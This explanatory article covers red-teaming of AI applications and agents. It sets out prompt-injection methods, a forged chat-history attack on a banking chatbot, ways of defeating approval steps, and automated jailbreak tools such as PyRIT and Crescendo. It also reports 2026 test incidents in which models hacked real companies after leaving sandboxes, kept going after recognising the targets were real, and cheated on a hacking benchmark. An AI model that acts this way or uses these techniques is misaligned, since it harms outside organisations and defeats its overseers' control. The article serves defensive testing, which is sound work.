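Attackers can get a model's weights if the company publishes them or someone steals them. They can then compute gradients as often as they like without the company noticing. In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that further training can remove a model's safeguards, so an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Attackers without the weights can get some of the same advantage from a similar public model, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

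Optimised attacks also matter when people must not notice the alteration. A phisher can blur a logo and hope that a hurried victim will miss it. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past both a filter and a moderator has much less room for visible changes, and using a gradient helps find the few that work.

The strongest reason to attack the model itself is to test a defence. A new filter may stop every known trick only because its designers had those tricks in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all from papers accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Some of them made the gradient useless to standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness. The researchers designed attacks to get around this problem and defeated seven of the nine defences. A company's red team can test its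 own product's defences in the same way, and access to the weights can give it an advantage over most outsiders.

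## Attacks on the whole application and its agents

A model that refuses every jailbreak can still be part of an unsafe product, for example if a pharmacy's server sends a customer someone else's prescription. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, whose clients pay hackers to look for flaws, told CSO Online that the model is only the engine. He wants testers to "red team the entire car", including the databases, payment systems and internal workflows connected to the model.

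### Ordinary software flaws

Microsoft's AI red team gave a talk at the BlueHat India security conference about the first 100 products it tested. According to the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), prompt injection gets all the attention, but traditional security failures still have "top billing". One example was login details left in a Copilot's source code.

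Bullwinkel and colleagues describe another case, in an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video and audio. The red team found the old version by scanning the services behind the application, then uploaded a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to addresses inside its own network, which an outsider couldn't have contacted directly. The server's response revealed details of internal resources. This attack is called server-side request forgery, and an attacker could potentially have used it to gain greater permissions in the system.

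The product team fixed the known flaw by updating FFmpeg. It also moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment with no network access, which limits the damage from any future flaw because a compromised copy could not contact other systems. Changes to the AI model would not have fixed the flaw or limited the damage.

The leak in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot had a different cause. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time so the user can start reading immediately. Encryption hides the characters in each token but may leave its length visible. Someone watching the network sees a series of lengths, such as three characters, then five, then two. Many words have five letters, but far fewer sensible sentences fit a whole series, so software can guess the most likely one. A developer could prevent this by padding every token to the same length or sending several tokens together.

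### How indirect prompt injection works

Indirect prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the conversation and any outside text reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Many applications search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to this sequence, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent also adds the results of its tools, such as the contents of a web page.

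The application can label each part of the model's input, but the labels are also just tokens. They make the model more likely to treat a document as information and the application developer's text as instructions, but they don't guarantee it. The model's developers trained it to follow instructions wherever they appear in a conversation, so if a sentence in a document looks like a command, the model may follow it too.

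Databases used to have a similar problem, in which an attacker could type a database command into a form and the server would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, and it has to interpret a document to summarise it or answer questions about it. Blocking every imperative sentence wouldn't work either, because ordinary emails are full of requests.

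To test whether an application follows instructions in the material it reads, a red team puts a harmless instruction in a document, then asks the application an ordinary question that leads it to read the document. If the instruction tells an agent to send a made-up customer record to a test address, the testers can check whether the record arrives. They can repeat the test with the instruction in an email, a calendar entry and a web page, since the application may filter only some sources.

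Bullwinkel and colleagues expect better defences to combine input filtering with training that teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above text from other sources. They think such measures can reduce the risk but not remove it, so they advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information it can see. If they are right, the most important protections are limits on what the application lets the model see and do.

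### From reconnaissance to stolen data

In one operation, Microsoft's red team combined several weaknesses to steal private user data from a test target. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how Microsoft repaired the product, but each stage of the attack suggests a barrier that was missing or too weak.

The testers began with reconnaissance, using prompt injections to learn the names of the application's internal Python functions. They wrote the injections in a language with little text online, in which the model had likely received less safety training. The application could have prevented this by withholding the function names from the model or by checking replies for them before they reached the user.

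Next, the testers used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions. The attack might have failed if the model had better separated instructions from documents, but no model does that reliably. A firmer barrier would have been ordinary software that required a person's approval before the system could turn outside material into a program.

Finally, the system ran the script, which sent private user data out of the application. Running the script in an isolated environment without internet access would have kept the data inside, even if the model had followed every malicious instruction. Restricting the script's access to the records it needed for its task would also have kept the data inside, provided those records weren't private.

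Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe a similar mixture of weaknesses in a banking chatbot. Both work for the Google subsidiary Mandiant, whose red team tested the chatbot before its release. The chatbot's software sent the conversation history to the user's device and accepted it back with the next message. The testers added fake messages to this history that appeared to come from the developer. The model treated them as genuine, which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts. They also found an exposed connection that let them take control of the database server.

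Safety training can't do much about a forged history, because the model has no independent record of what was said. Daniels and Muneer recommend that the server attach a cryptographic signature to the history, so that the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The server should also reject any user message that claims a developer's authority. Their other lessons are to protect every stage from data collection to deployment, scan all the software for known flaws, and send the application's logs to a central system that can detect an attack in progress. Mandiant sells this kind of assessment, and one chatbot is too small a sample to show how common these mistakes are. Still, the remedies cost little compared with retraining a model.

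### What tools, memory and permissions add

Tools turn a model's text into actions. At BlueHat, Microsoft's team showed how a simple jailbreak could have deleted tables from a live database connected to a Copilot. In a chatbot without tools, the same jailbreak might have produced only an embarrassing reply.

An agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do when an attacker tricks it. The Hacker News reports an experiment by the security company Varonis with OpenClaw, free software for building agents. Varonis gave an agent a mailbox full of invented business data and sent it one plain email. In response, the agent forwarded fake passwords for a cloud service and a fake customer list to an outside address. No software patch fixes that weakness, so the owner can only restrict what the agent may do on its own, for instance by letting it draft messages but not send them to new addresses.

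Memory can make an attack last. If a hidden instruction in an email gets an agent to save a false fact or a new rule, the agent may retrieve it weeks later, long after the user has deleted the email. Microsoft's team included a case study of this kind of attack in its first taxonomy of agent failures, announced in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses it to steal data. The suggested defences include requiring outside approval for every change to the memory, limiting which parts of the system can read it, and restricting the format of what it stores.

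That taxonomy drew on Microsoft's own red teaming, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers. It separated security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older problems that agents make worse. A breakdown in communication between two agents is a new failure, while bias and invented facts are older problems that matter more when an agent acts on them.

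After another year of operations, the team added seven categories in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026):

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | A plugin or tool from another company contains written instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task steer the agent towards a different goal |
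| Trust escalation between agents | One agent claims a role or permission it doesn't have, and another accepts the claim |
| Visual attack | An agent that operates a computer screen reads instructions that a person wouldn't notice |
| Session contamination | Information planted early in a session distorts the agent's later decisions |
| Plugin and protocol abuse | An attacker exploits the standard ways of connecting models to tools |
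| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, hidden instructions or rules for seeking approval |

Older security checks may not be enough to catch attacks in the supply-chain category. A conventional supply-chain attack hides malicious code in a component that other programs use, and a scanner can search for that code. An agent also reads a tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so an attacker can put harmful instructions there in plain English. Microsoft recommends treating these descriptions as code by checking where they came from and monitoring them for changes. The company had reason to worry because investigators found 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's add-on marketplace soon after the software launched in January 2026. Some of the plugins stole passwords while posing as trading bots.

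Capability disclosure helps explain the reconnaissance stage of Microsoft's data-theft operation. The team often got useful details just by asking the agent, and many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on those details. Leaked instructions are mainly embarrassing in an ordinary chatbot, but an attacker can use an agent's instructions to learn which tools exist and when the system will ask for permission.

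Asking a person to approve risky actions was a weak defence. Microsoft's testers defeated approval steps more consistently than any other protection. Users who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Some systems let the model decide when to ask for approval, and the model sometimes doesn't ask. An attacker can also split a dangerous action into steps that each look harmless. In several operations, the testers used an outside input to cause a serious result, such as data theft, without the user doing anything after starting the agent.

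Microsoft suggests that ordinary software, rather than the model, should decide when approval is necessary. The approval request should show the combined effect of all the steps and should be generated from the actual commands, because a compromised agent may write a misleading description of them. Irreversible actions should need stricter approval.

Microsoft says that testers defeated approval steps at "very high frequency" but gives no success rates or number of operations. The finding is a good reason to test approval steps, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own would fail. It also shows the limits of testing a model alone, since testers who only send the model single prompts can't discover that a user approves the fortieth request without reading it.

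### Why AI and cybersecurity red teams are converging

A database specialist would recognise one of the banking chatbot's faults, but recognising the other required knowing how language models treat developer messages. Agents make such combinations of faults more common because a manipulated model can now use the accounts, files and networks that cybersecurity teams protect. This overlap is drawing Microsoft's two red teams together.

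But some failures will still need different testers. CSO Online reports that Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, and the airline ended up in court after a customer relied on it. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so a team that only imitates intruders would have had no reason to look for the error. Combining the teams helps most when an attack crosses from the model into other software.

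### Tests that reached real companies

Testing agents can be dangerous. Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into an imitation company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. They reduce the model's safeguards to see everything it can do. The exercise normally takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no route to outside systems. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during such tests.

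Anthropic's incidents began with an internet connection that should have been closed. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company describes a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests. The instructions told each Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the sandbox was connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents:

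- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model's written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
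- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), but later withdrew that judgement. In a fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most reruns.

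The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the July search had missed and that went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The office of US Representative Casar had already criticised Anthropic in a letter for leaving the earliest of the first three incidents undetected for about three months.

Google's incident had a similar cause. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that a test by Irregular in May gave Gemini internet access by mistake. The model entered three companies' systems while working on a task about a fictional company. Google said the model stopped each time before doing further damage. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of the breaches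 at the end of July and decided it didn't need to disclose them publicly.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its AI models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had inadvertently allowed internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

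In July, OpenAI's models breached the live systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during a test that gave them no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) says the models got access by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) groups OpenAI with the companies affected by Irregular's configuration problem, but OpenAI describes the Hugging Face test as internal. Irregular's denial that the problem involved a "sandbox escape" fits the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases but not OpenAI's.

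OpenAI's models reached the internet through the software flaw. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes their search for answers there to several habits, including cheating to get a better score and persisting with apparently impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made cheating more likely.

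Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team noticed some of these signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance, and testing resumed. OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

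Testers also sometimes give a model internet access deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a live connection during its own testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Closing accidental connections would not have prevented this, so testers who need internet access have to watch what the model does online and be able to stop it.

### Making the test environments safer

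Irregular said it had fixed all known issues on its side, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the sandbox's configuration. The company has since moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added software that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

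Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules. By default, a test should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before each evaluation. Testers should first ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Every prompt should state which systems the model may attack and tell it not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no connection. That instruction still applies if the test turns out to be connected, whereas a model wrongly told that it is offline may treat real companies as part of the test.

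OpenAI has been building more isolated sandboxes and networks in which a single compromised program can't open a route to the internet. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

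When Anthropic tested new monitors on its three main incidents, those that reviewed transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitors that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning therefore cannot replace checking which computers it contacts.

Both companies are also trying to remove the pressure to cheat. Anthropic wants testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved before they run it, and OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't know how well those figures predict behaviour on the real internet, but a 30% failure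 rate is far too high to rely on a model to stay inside a sandbox it can get out of.

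## Automating the attacks and what people still do

Testing even one ordinary product can take more attempts than people have time to make. Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot for 40 kinds of harm. If it writes one request for each, phrases it ten ways, and tries each phrasing 50 times because the answers vary, it will get 20,000 responses. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 167 hours to send the prompts and read the answers, and would have to start again whenever the product team switched models.

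Microsoft's red team turned to automation as the number of products grew. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the team's own software, PyRIT, moved it from fully manual probing to testing that people direct and software helps carry out. They say PyRIT finds serious flaws faster, but give no figures for hours saved or extra failures found.

### The parts of PyRIT

PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool, is free software that anyone can use or extend. Microsoft compares its parts to Lego bricks, because a tester can swap one without rebuilding the rest. Here is how they might fit together in a test of the pharmacy's chatbot:

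| Part | What it does | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | States what the attack should achieve | The chatbot recommends an unsafe dose |
| Prompt set | Supplies the opening messages | Fifty questions about common painkillers |
| Converter | Changes the form of a message | Translates each question into Dutch |
| Attack strategy | Decides what to send next | Asks follow-up questions, up to ten messages |
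| Target | Receives the message | A test copy of the chatbot |
| Scorer | Judges the response | Checks the dose against the safe limit |

Many prompts can serve one objective, and a prompt may hide that objective. In an example from Microsoft's release notes for PyRIT, a user mourning a relative asks for offensive jokes like the ones the relative used to tell. A scorer given only this message might check whether the reply was comforting. Including the objective tells the scorer to look for offensive jokes.

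Testers can stack converters. One might rephrase a question in 100 ways and another place each version over an image, so a short list of prompts becomes thousands of tests.

PyRIT can also target the systems around a model. To test indirect prompt injection, it can save a document containing the attack to a storage account, then send an ordinary question to the application that reads from that account. In *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a Talk Python podcast interview, Roman Lutz of Microsoft recommends testing through the same screens customers use. Otherwise, the tester may attack the wrong version of the model or miss a fault in the code around it.

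PyRIT also records every conversation and score, and an attack strategy needs these records to continue a conversation. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, an outside review, recommends storing the records in an isolated environment because they contain harmful prompts and possibly leaked data.

### How the loop works

In the simplest automated attack, a second language model writes the prompts. It receives the objective and writes a message to the target. The target replies, and a grader scores the reply against the objective. The attacking model then uses the reply and the score to revise its message. The loop ends when the grader scores a reply as successful or the attempts run out.

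Suppose the objective is to get another customer's order details from the pharmacy's chatbot. The attacking model sends a direct request, and the chatbot refuses on privacy grounds. The grader scores this 1 out of 10. The attacking model then rewords the request as routine account work, and the chatbot reveals only the date of the order. The grader raises the score to 4, so the next message builds on that approach. Nobody had to write the second message in advance, and a fixed list of prompts might not have contained it.

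The attacking model needs weak safeguards, or it may refuse to generate attacks. Microsoft's team uses uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4 for this. The grader matters just as much, because if it gives high scores to harmless nonsense, the attacking model will produce more of it.

A single chain of revisions can use all its attempts improving a bad idea. PyRIT therefore includes a tree search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which follows several ideas at once. For example, it might start with three promising messages and write four variations of each. If five of the twelve drift away from the objective, it discards them, sends the other seven to the target, and keeps the three with the best scores for the next round. This uses more attempts per round, but the search can continue when one idea fails.

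Crescendo, the strategy that starts with harmless questions, runs the loop inside a single conversation. At each turn, the attacking model uses the conversation so far to write a message slightly closer to the objective. If the target refuses, the software can delete that exchange from the history and try a smaller step. Real users can delete exchanges only if the product allows it, so testers should check this before they report the result as a realistic attack.

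*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) automated another conversational attack, Red Queen, in which the user claims to want help preventing a crime. Red Queen's inventors had written 560 versions. Lempinen and colleagues chose 25 that would be harmful in almost any product, added an attacking model, and tested nine recently released language models, all of which were vulnerable to some degree. The grader, also a language model, judged 92% of cases correctly.

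### Training a model to attack

In the loops above, the attacking model gets feedback during an attack but doesn't learn from it permanently. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely in later attacks.

An attack model rewarded only for successful attacks tends to repeat itself, leaving the company with thousands of copies of one finding. Once the model finds an attack that works, using it again earns the full reward, while trying something new risks earning nothing.

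*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to solve this. The researchers first used a language model to produce a large, varied list of goals, some invented and some taken from requests written by human red-teamers. Each goal came with a yes-or-no question for the grader. In one harmless example, the goal was to get the target to urge its user to exercise every day, and the question was whether the answer did so.

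The attacking model then made a series of attempts at each goal. For every attempt after the first, its reward was:

reward = success × novelty × brevity

Novelty was 1 minus the attempt's similarity to the most similar earlier one. A near-copy of an old attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty earns 0.09 when the two are multiplied, before the brevity term. A less reliable but newer attack that scores 0.6 for success and 0.7 for novelty earns 0.42. The brevity term was meant to stop the model from padding its attacks with random text to make them look different.

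Even so, the attacks could all follow one pattern on different subjects, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal and measured novelty on the rest, which was mostly style.

They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 on 5,000 goals and tested them against GPT-4 Turbo on another 654. On both measures of variety, 0 would mean that all the attacks were the same:

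| Method | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Varied goals and example attacks | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Added reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks. An attack counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation software flagged the answer as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether the answer met the specific goal, the success rate for the methods that rewarded novelty fell to about 3%. The attacking model had mostly learned to trigger the moderation software without achieving the goal it was given. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

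The method worked better for indirect prompt injection, where each goal's own question was the only test of success. The full method succeeded there 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone.

OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click, type and read a user's email. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacking model revises its draft several times before submitting it.

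In one attack that OpenAI found through automated testing, a malicious email is waiting in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that some attacks steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

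OpenAI's account is the best evidence from a company that an automated attacker can find new attacks on an agent, but it doesn't give success rates or say how many new strategies the attacker found. The attacking model could also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. That access helps OpenAI find flaws before criminals do, but it makes the results a poor guide to how easily a criminal would find them.

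### Scanners

Many product teams can't train an attacker model and want a quick check. They can use garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents it as a first test for a company's internal chatbot. Each probe sends prepared prompts aimed at one weakness, and a detector checks the answers. The prompts stay largely the same, so a team can run the scan before and after a change and compare the results.

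Garak's fixed prompts are also its main weakness. A developer can train a model to refuse them without making it much safer, and none of them will mention the pharmacy's prescriptions. Lempinen and colleagues, citing an earlier review of such tools, list garak's weaknesses as its reliance on fixed attacks, high margin of error and limited room for customisation. The review also criticised PyRIT for needing a lot of skilled prompt writing and for low success with single-message attacks.

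Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes a service that falls between garak and a custom PyRIT attack. The service starts with prepared prompts for each type of harm, transforms them with PyRIT's converters and strategies, and uses another model to grade the answers. Reversing the letters of a request, for example, may get an answer from a target that refuses the same request in plain English. Microsoft released the service as a public preview in April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

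In a demonstration, Microsoft ran it against one application using three different small models. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 2% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 12.5% with a 3-billion-parameter Hermes 3. The developer had expected the 0% result, partly because Microsoft's cloud puts a content filter around GPT-4o mini. The scores therefore compare the models together with any filters around them, and the Llama model might have done as well behind the same filter.

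In November 2025 the service gained tests for agents, which Microsoft (2025) describes in a post for developers. One test connects the agent to imitation tools that hold invented bank or medical details, tries to get the agent to reveal them, and scans its answers for text in the same format as those details. It counts an account number as a leak even if the agent made it up, so someone has to check whether a leak is real. Another test looks for forbidden actions, such as moving money without approval. The service drafts the list of these actions, but a person must confirm it before the test can run.

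Both tests work only in English and with a single message. The service also doesn't support agents that operate a browser or a computer screen, so it could not have tested Atlas. An outside review, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, found related gaps in PyRIT itself, including in tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long periods. A clean scan would reveal little about an agent's vulnerability to an attack like the data theft in which Microsoft's testers combined reconnaissance, a hidden instruction and a script.

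### What a budget might buy

The following numbers are invented. The pharmacy tests its chatbot in three ways and counts failures as distinct only if they need separate fixes.

| | People | Scanner | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Successful attempts | 30 | 240 | 900 |
| Success rate | 7.5% | 2% | 30% |
| Staff hours, including review | 40 | 10 | 24 |
| Distinct failures | 9 | 4 | 6 |

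The adaptive attacker has the highest success rate, but its 900 successes involve just six distinct problems. The scanner finds more distinct failures per staff hour than the other methods. People find the largest number of distinct failures overall, but they cost the most.

The overlap also matters. Suppose the people and the scanner both found two of the same failures, the people and the adaptive attacker both found another, and the two programs both found one more. The pharmacy would then have 15 distinct failures, and the programs would have found nine of them in 34 staff hours. It would make sense to run the programs first, so that people could spend their 40 hours looking for other failures.

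### How people and automated attackers compare

Comparisons of automated and manual attacks give mixed results. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on Crucible, an online environment for practising attacks on language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation helped most where the attacker had to work through many possibilities, while people did better on some challenges that called for a creative idea. Successful manual attempts were typically about five times faster.

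These figures come from platform users who chose their own methods, so those who wrote programs may simply have been more skilled. The speed advantage could also be misleading if people working by hand mostly solved the easier challenges.

People did better in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which compared a human red-teaming contest with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker tried to inject instructions into a defended agent. The search succeeded in 69% of scenarios within 800 queries. The contestants as a group generally needed fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50. But the researchers counted a scenario as a human success if any contestant solved it, and people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The result therefore supports holding a contest more strongly than it supports relying on two or three employees.

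People also had the advantage over language models in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), where both rewrote statements to fool a classifier that tries to tell lies from truthful statements. Before the rewriting, the classifier would rank a random lie as more deceptive than a random truth 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 77% after the models' rewriting and to 59% after the humans'. People needed more attempts to disguise a lie, about 4.2 on average compared with 2.4 for the models. Much of the comparison was exploratory, and fooling a lie detector is only loosely related to attacking a chatbot.

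Automated attackers also depend on human ideas, though perhaps less than one would expect. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) presents a system that chooses attacks from a library and can add its own. It succeeded 75% of the time using only human-designed attacks and 78% using only attacks it proposed. It did better with both, though the paper gives the combined rate as 82% in one place and 86% in another.

All four studies gave the attackers a goal and a clear test of success, so they can't show whether people or programs are better at noticing failures nobody had thought to define. Noticing such failures is a large part of a red team's job.

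### What still needs people

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using tools such as PyRIT to take people out of the process. Someone has to decide which harms matter most in a particular product and how an attacker might combine its weaknesses. A program can send 10,000 messages about painkillers, but if the pharmacy is more worried about leaked prescriptions, a person has to set the program up to test for those.

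Microsoft's team finds that language models grade simple cases well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and in several operations the team had to ask experts about content that neither its own members nor a model could assess. That finding dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better in these fields. A company can check this by having experts grade a sample of the answers a model has graded.

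Other judgements depend on how a person would feel. When a chatbot talks to someone who has just lost a relative, Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to ask whether they find its answers uncomfortable and how people in different situations might react to them. People have to write the resulting guidelines before an automated grader can apply them.

Automated graders can also miss new kinds of harm. A tester who heard GPT-4o unexpectedly imitate a user's voice knew at once that something was wrong, but a grader checking for violent or sexual content would have passed the recording. Once people have described such a failure, the team can add it to PyRIT as an objective and test every later version for it.

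Cultural knowledge is harder to turn into an objective, because what counts as harmful can vary by country. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in four languages and found that refusals learned in English carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The test did not show whether the team was looking for the right harms in each place.

A converter can translate an English prompt about a religious insult into Dutch, but the translation may not offend anyone in the Netherlands, and the English set may not include the remarks that would offend people there. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore want people from different cultures to help define the harms as well as translate the prompts.

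## Scoring the results and working out what they show

An automated attack can produce thousands of responses, but most readers of the red team's report will see only the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. That rate depends not only on the product but also on what the team counts as an attempt, who grades the responses and which attacks the team chose.

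### How repeated attempts change the rate

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the success rate per try and *k* is the number of tries. A red team could truthfully report 1%, which fits a customer who asks once, or 63%, which fits an attacker who can keep trying. Neither figure is much use unless the report also gives the number of tries.

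Tries often aren't independent. If the developer sets a model to always choose the most likely token, repeating a prompt will usually produce the same answer, so 100 tries reveal little more than one. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. If the company suspends the account after ten suspicious messages, the attacker's chance of success is under 10%.

The formula also misleads when testers put an average into it. Imagine 100 harmful requests and two chatbots. Chatbot A has a slight weakness to every request, each of which works 1% of the time. Chatbot B has one fault to repair, which lets one request work every time, and the other 99 never work. If testers send each request once, both chatbots should score about 1%. If they send each request 100 times and count the requests that succeed at least once, A scores about 63% and B still scores 1%.

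### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a red team collects 1,000 responses, of which 10 are harmful. Its automated grader catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9 harmful responses and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The team would report an attack success rate of almost 6% when the true rate is 1%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

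expected reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A team that knows its grader's two error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one, but a small mistake in those error rates can change the result a lot. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same reported figure would imply a true rate of about 2.2%, more than twice the estimate at 5%. Experts would have to check about 1,800 harmless responses to measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point.

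People can save work by reading only the 59 or so flagged responses and discarding the false alarms, but they will miss one harmful response among the roughly 941 that the grader passed. If they also read 100 of the passed responses at random, they would have about a one in nine chance of finding it.

Some graders do better than the one in this example. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for misuse. It caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, including 94% of the high-priority ones, and its false-alarm rate was 1%. With the 78% and 1% rates, about 44% of the flags in the example would be real. But they compared one AI grader with another, so a harm that both overlooked wouldn't count as a miss.

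A grader's errors can also differ from one product to the next. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it reports a harmful answer rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. In practice, researchers found that their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

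### Fifty pictures of a boss

Even a perfect grader sees only a sample of what a model could produce. Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias by generating 50 pictures per prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four of the pictures but no totals, so suppose, for illustration, that 35 of the 50 showed the boss as a man.

The observed share is 70%, but another 50 pictures would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 81%. The method used to calculate it captures the true share in about 95% of repeated tests. The team could fairly say that the generator shows men more than half the time for this prompt, but not whether the imbalance is slight or strong. If only 28 pictures had shown a man, the interval would run from 42% to 69%, which includes an even split.

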